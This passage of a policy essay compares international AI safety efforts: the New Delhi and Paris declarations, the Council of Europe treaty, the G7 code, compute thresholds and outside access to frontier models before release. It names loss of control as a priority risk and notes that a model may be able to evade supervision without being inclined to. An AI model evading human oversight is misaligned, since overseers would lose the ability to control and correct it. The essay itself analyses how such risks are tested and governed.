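By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the summits' main subject had moved from the dangers of advanced AI to its practical effects (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Eighty-seven countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, along with the EU and a UN agency (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and advice that countries can adapt to their own needs. Critics found the text too generic to protect the public (AFP, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026).

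A shared collection of benchmarks could help institutes that can't afford to write their own. But if India and Kenya each adapt the same benchmark, their scores may no longer be comparable, and the declaration doesn't assign anyone to keep the versions consistent.

Companies made a more useful promise in New Delhi, agreeing to strengthen their testing in languages that AI developers have neglected (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed, as did the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI (Telecom Live, *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) traces the pledge to years of research and advocacy by specialists in language technology. Those specialists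 had set this part of the summit's agenda, and someone still has to choose the languages, tasks and rules for passing.

The same companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems. This data could eventually help show whether AI tests reflect real use, much as fuel meters now show whether laboratory emissions tests are realistic. However, the companies would be collecting and reporting the data themselves.

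### The Paris Call

In September 2026, about 20 countries and the EU called for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluations, and a study of whether to create an international body to set rules for advanced AI and check compliance. Laurence reported in *L'IA va-t-elle trop vite ?* that the United States, China and France did not sign the call.

France then organised a declaration of its own, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The signatories promised to build on the Network's work with a common framework for evaluating advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They gave priority to cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers agreed to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models.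 Non-sensitive results would appear in a standard format in a public repository.

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories announced by the Canadian prime minister's office: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four civil society groups. Global News also names Japan, which is not on the Canadian list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign.

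Of the six countries, only Canada and France have their own seats in the Network, although the EU represents Finland and the Netherlands indirectly. Britain, which coordinates the Network, took part in the meeting but is not on the list. It offered its institute's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Most of the signatories therefore can't direct the Network, even though they built their plan around it.

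That group also has little ready for them on some points. Its July guide leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, which matter for loss of control because a model may be able to evade supervision without being inclined to. In February its members hadn't agreed how flexible to make a standard report template, which the Paris repository needs. If the Network publishes a template or a loss-of-control testing method in 2027, the Call may have influenced its agenda. Guidance on what agents can do would be weaker evidence of that influence, because AISI had announced that subject in July.

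The Call has no sanctions or binding deadlines, as Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had no objection to the text, but that such promises had failed before without regulators to follow them up. The Seoul commitments partly support his view. Their deadline probably led some companies to publish frameworks, but OpenAI still didn't explain its thresholds.

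### The Council of Europe's treaty and the Hiroshima code

A binding agreement can leave as much undefined as a summit declaration. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI among international efforts that many researchers consider insufficient because so many rest on voluntary promises or broad principles. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needed five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to take effect.

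A country that ratifies the treaty must make sure someone assesses the risks AI systems pose to those values. Where appropriate, it must also require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. The treaty doesn't specify which tasks the tests should use or which results are acceptable. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but gives each country more freedom in how it deals with other companies.

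The committee that negotiated the treaty also adopted a method for assessing these risks, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. It has four parts. An assessor first looks at the system and its setting to see which rights it might affect, then consults the people concerned. The assessor then estimates how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm would be, and plans how to reduce the harms. For CV-sorting software, an assessor might ask rejected applicants whether they could appeal, which no benchmark would reveal.

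HUDERIA isn't binding, so a country can carry out the treaty with another method. It also doesn't supply a hacking benchmark or a rule for passing one. It will therefore probably have little influence on tests of advanced models, whatever the treaty's legal force. It could have more effect on a city deciding whether to buy software for its welfare office, because it requires assessors to consult people who may raise problems that engineers hadn't thought of.

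The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023, covers advanced AI more directly but is voluntary. It asks developers to find and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including through internal and independent external testing. Leaders at the Seoul summit in May 2024 supported putting the code into practice (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

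The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then turned the code into a questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025. Companies describe how they assess risks and test their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. This may encourage a company to start external testing so that it has something to report. But two companies can both answer that they use external testers, even if one hired them for a week and the other for six months.

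Officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, around a meeting of G7 technology ministers, but the leaders' texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Work on the process had continued without the leaders' attention, much as the Network's work had after Paris.

### The case for working groups

The argument that working groups matter more than summits goes like this:

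1. Summit declarations leave the important terms of a test undefined.
2. Someone has to define those terms before anyone can run the test.
3. The declarations permit several definitions, which produce different results.
4. Once someone has chosen a definition, it tends to last.

If all four statements are true, the people who define the terms have more influence on the test than the governments that signed the declaration.

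Governments leave most testing terms open, using phrases such as "appropriate evaluation metrics". But they sometimes decide questions that test designers cannot decide for them. In Seoul, ministers identified help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as severe risks. The companies also promised to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A company that takes this promise seriously has to stop if the evidence is inconclusive.

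That choice about the burden of proof can matter more than the choice of tasks. Suppose a model answers difficult biology questions well, but nobody knows whether it could help a beginner make a weapon. This result is a reason to hold the model back if the developer has to show that it is safe, but the developer can release it if a government has to show that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues found some researchers who wanted developers to provide positive evidence of safety, and another who looked for tests that would convince policymakers of danger.

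Someone also has to decide what a test consists of before anyone can run it. The companies in Seoul promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) shows how much that phrase leaves open. It proposes that companies report, among other things, where their computing clusters are, which internal and external groups will evaluate the model, and how many weeks those groups will have.

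But the people who define a vague phrase needn't belong to a working group. In this case outside researchers proposed a definition, and in practice the developer decides. The argument therefore shows that whoever defines the terms has influence, but separate evidence is needed to show that working groups define them. Sometimes nobody defines the phrase and the test doesn't take place, which may suit a company that didn't want the test.

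Different definitions can change the outcome. For example, the same agent scores 70% or 82% depending on whether a refusal counts as safe. Thresholds vary even more. Scholefield and colleagues collected proposals to regulate models according to training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (operations) | Would it cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations? |
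|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Yes |
| Treaty proposal by Bilge | 10²³ | Yes |
| Proposal by Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| PauseAI's proposal | 10²⁵ | No |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | No |
| Biden administration's reporting rule | 10²⁶ | No |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. This is partly because the rules impose different duties, and a reporting duty can have a different threshold from a requirement for strict supervision. But a declaration that only mentions "thresholds" would be compatible with any of these thresholds.

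Experts disagree on how to narrow the choice of thresholds. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, while others thought companies could game them and that they would soon become ineffective. Most agreed that compute alone can't show whether a risk is unacceptable. The experts also disagreed about what companies should do after crossing a threshold.

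Some choices matter less. In the Network's hacking tests, changing the benchmark had a very large effect on the results, but changing the instructions had no significant effect. A group that chooses the benchmark may therefore have much more influence than one that writes the instructions, even if it spends far less time on the work.

The claim that definitions last has the weakest support. A working group's choice can last, but it isn't guaranteed to. The Network replaced most of its tasks from one exercise to the next, and ISO/IEC 42001 didn't become the EU's legal benchmark for AI management, although it already existed.

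The most durable choice so far has been to let developers write their own safety frameworks and set their own thresholds. No standards committee designed this arrangement, and developers did most of the early writing. Leading companies had adopted it before the Seoul summit, where governments persuaded others to accept it. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must write one too.

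### What governments can give and take away

The main argument for the influence of summits is that they helped create the working groups. Without the Network, its members couldn't have designed its tests. A critic could also argue that experts only fill in details within limits that politicians set.

This is convincing for the Network's origins but less so for its tests. The leaders in Seoul asked for joint evaluations but didn't mention translated bank fraud, a limit of 2.5 million tokens or how to treat refusals. Other leaders with the same aim would probably have founded a similar network, but the pass rule could easily have been different if other experts had written it. The leaders had a large influence on whether the tests took place and almost none on what an agent had to do to pass.

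Governments can also override the experts, through decisions that don't require knowing how to score an AI agent. According to CADE, the participating governments decided to rename the Network and change its mandate. The United States stayed out of the third exercise, and European legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules when the standards were late.

Politicians can therefore block or redirect a test far more easily than they can rewrite it. But blocking doesn't always work. The third exercise went ahead without the Americans and ran partly on their software. A committee's work can also outlast the political support that started it if someone else keeps funding it.

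The threat of an override may affect a text even if no government carries it out. If experts expect their government to reject a rule on refusals, they may leave it out of the first draft. The published text would then look like their own technical judgement, although politicians had effectively blocked the alternative. Researchers could find evidence of this in interviews or early drafts, but not by comparing the declaration with the final guide.

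### The tests that decide releases

Working groups face more competition for influence from developers than from politicians. When a company tests a new model a few days before releasing it, that test directly affects the decision to release. The Network's guide affects that decision only if the company, or someone with power over it, has adopted the guide.

Google, for example, defined a safety threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro and judged whether the model had crossed it. In 2025 Google reported that the model had become much better at assisting with serious cyberattacks and had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. That alert is supposed to come before the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards, so releasing the model didn't necessarily break the rules Google had written for itself.

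Developers have good reasons to write some tests themselves. They can examine unfinished models, and they know which training methods might produce a new ability. A committee in another country would find out much later. But a test that finds a problem can delay a release, so developers have an incentive to choose a threshold that their next model won't cross. The usual remedy is to bring in outsiders who can run their own tests.

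AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues for evaluations by third parties, describes what those outsiders need. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions:

- Evaluators must at least be able to put their own questions to the model, and ideally they can examine its internal workings.
- They need enough computing power to explore unexpected results and repeat tests.
- They need enough time for a thorough assessment.
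- They must control the scope and methods of their work and how they present the results.

An evaluator given three days and a fixed list of questions would fail AEF-1's conditions, however good the questions were. But AEF-1 doesn't specify the tasks or which result should prevent a release. An evaluator could meet every condition and find a serious danger, and the developer could still go ahead with the release. As Adan and colleagues point out, the standard also applies only once an evaluator has gained access.

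In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave outside organizations more access. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR would have access much like that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on limited redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

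Embedded assessors should have better access than evaluators who see only a finished model. They can learn about a test that a company considered and dropped, which would never appear in a published report. Whether they also control their work, as AEF-1 requires, depends on details such as scope. OpenAI's assessors work within a scope agreed with the company. If it covers hacking but not manipulation, they may be free to criticise the hacking test but unable to ask why nobody tested for manipulation.

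These arrangements give the assessors a way to change a test before a release, which the Network lacks, but the company still decides whether to release. An assessor may persuade a company to add harder tasks, but the company can keep its existing tasks and publish the disagreement. It would then have to explain that choice to customers and regulators, so a critical report could still have some effect.

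Working groups and developers are also not fully separate. METR compared the early company frameworks, supplied an example protocol that the Network's guide refers evaluators to, and now has staff inside Anthropic. If it recommends the same way of testing agents in all these roles, that method could spread to governments and companies without a vote in SC 42 or a mention in a summit declaration. Measuring how much METR changed the companies' testing would require their test plans from before its staff arrived.
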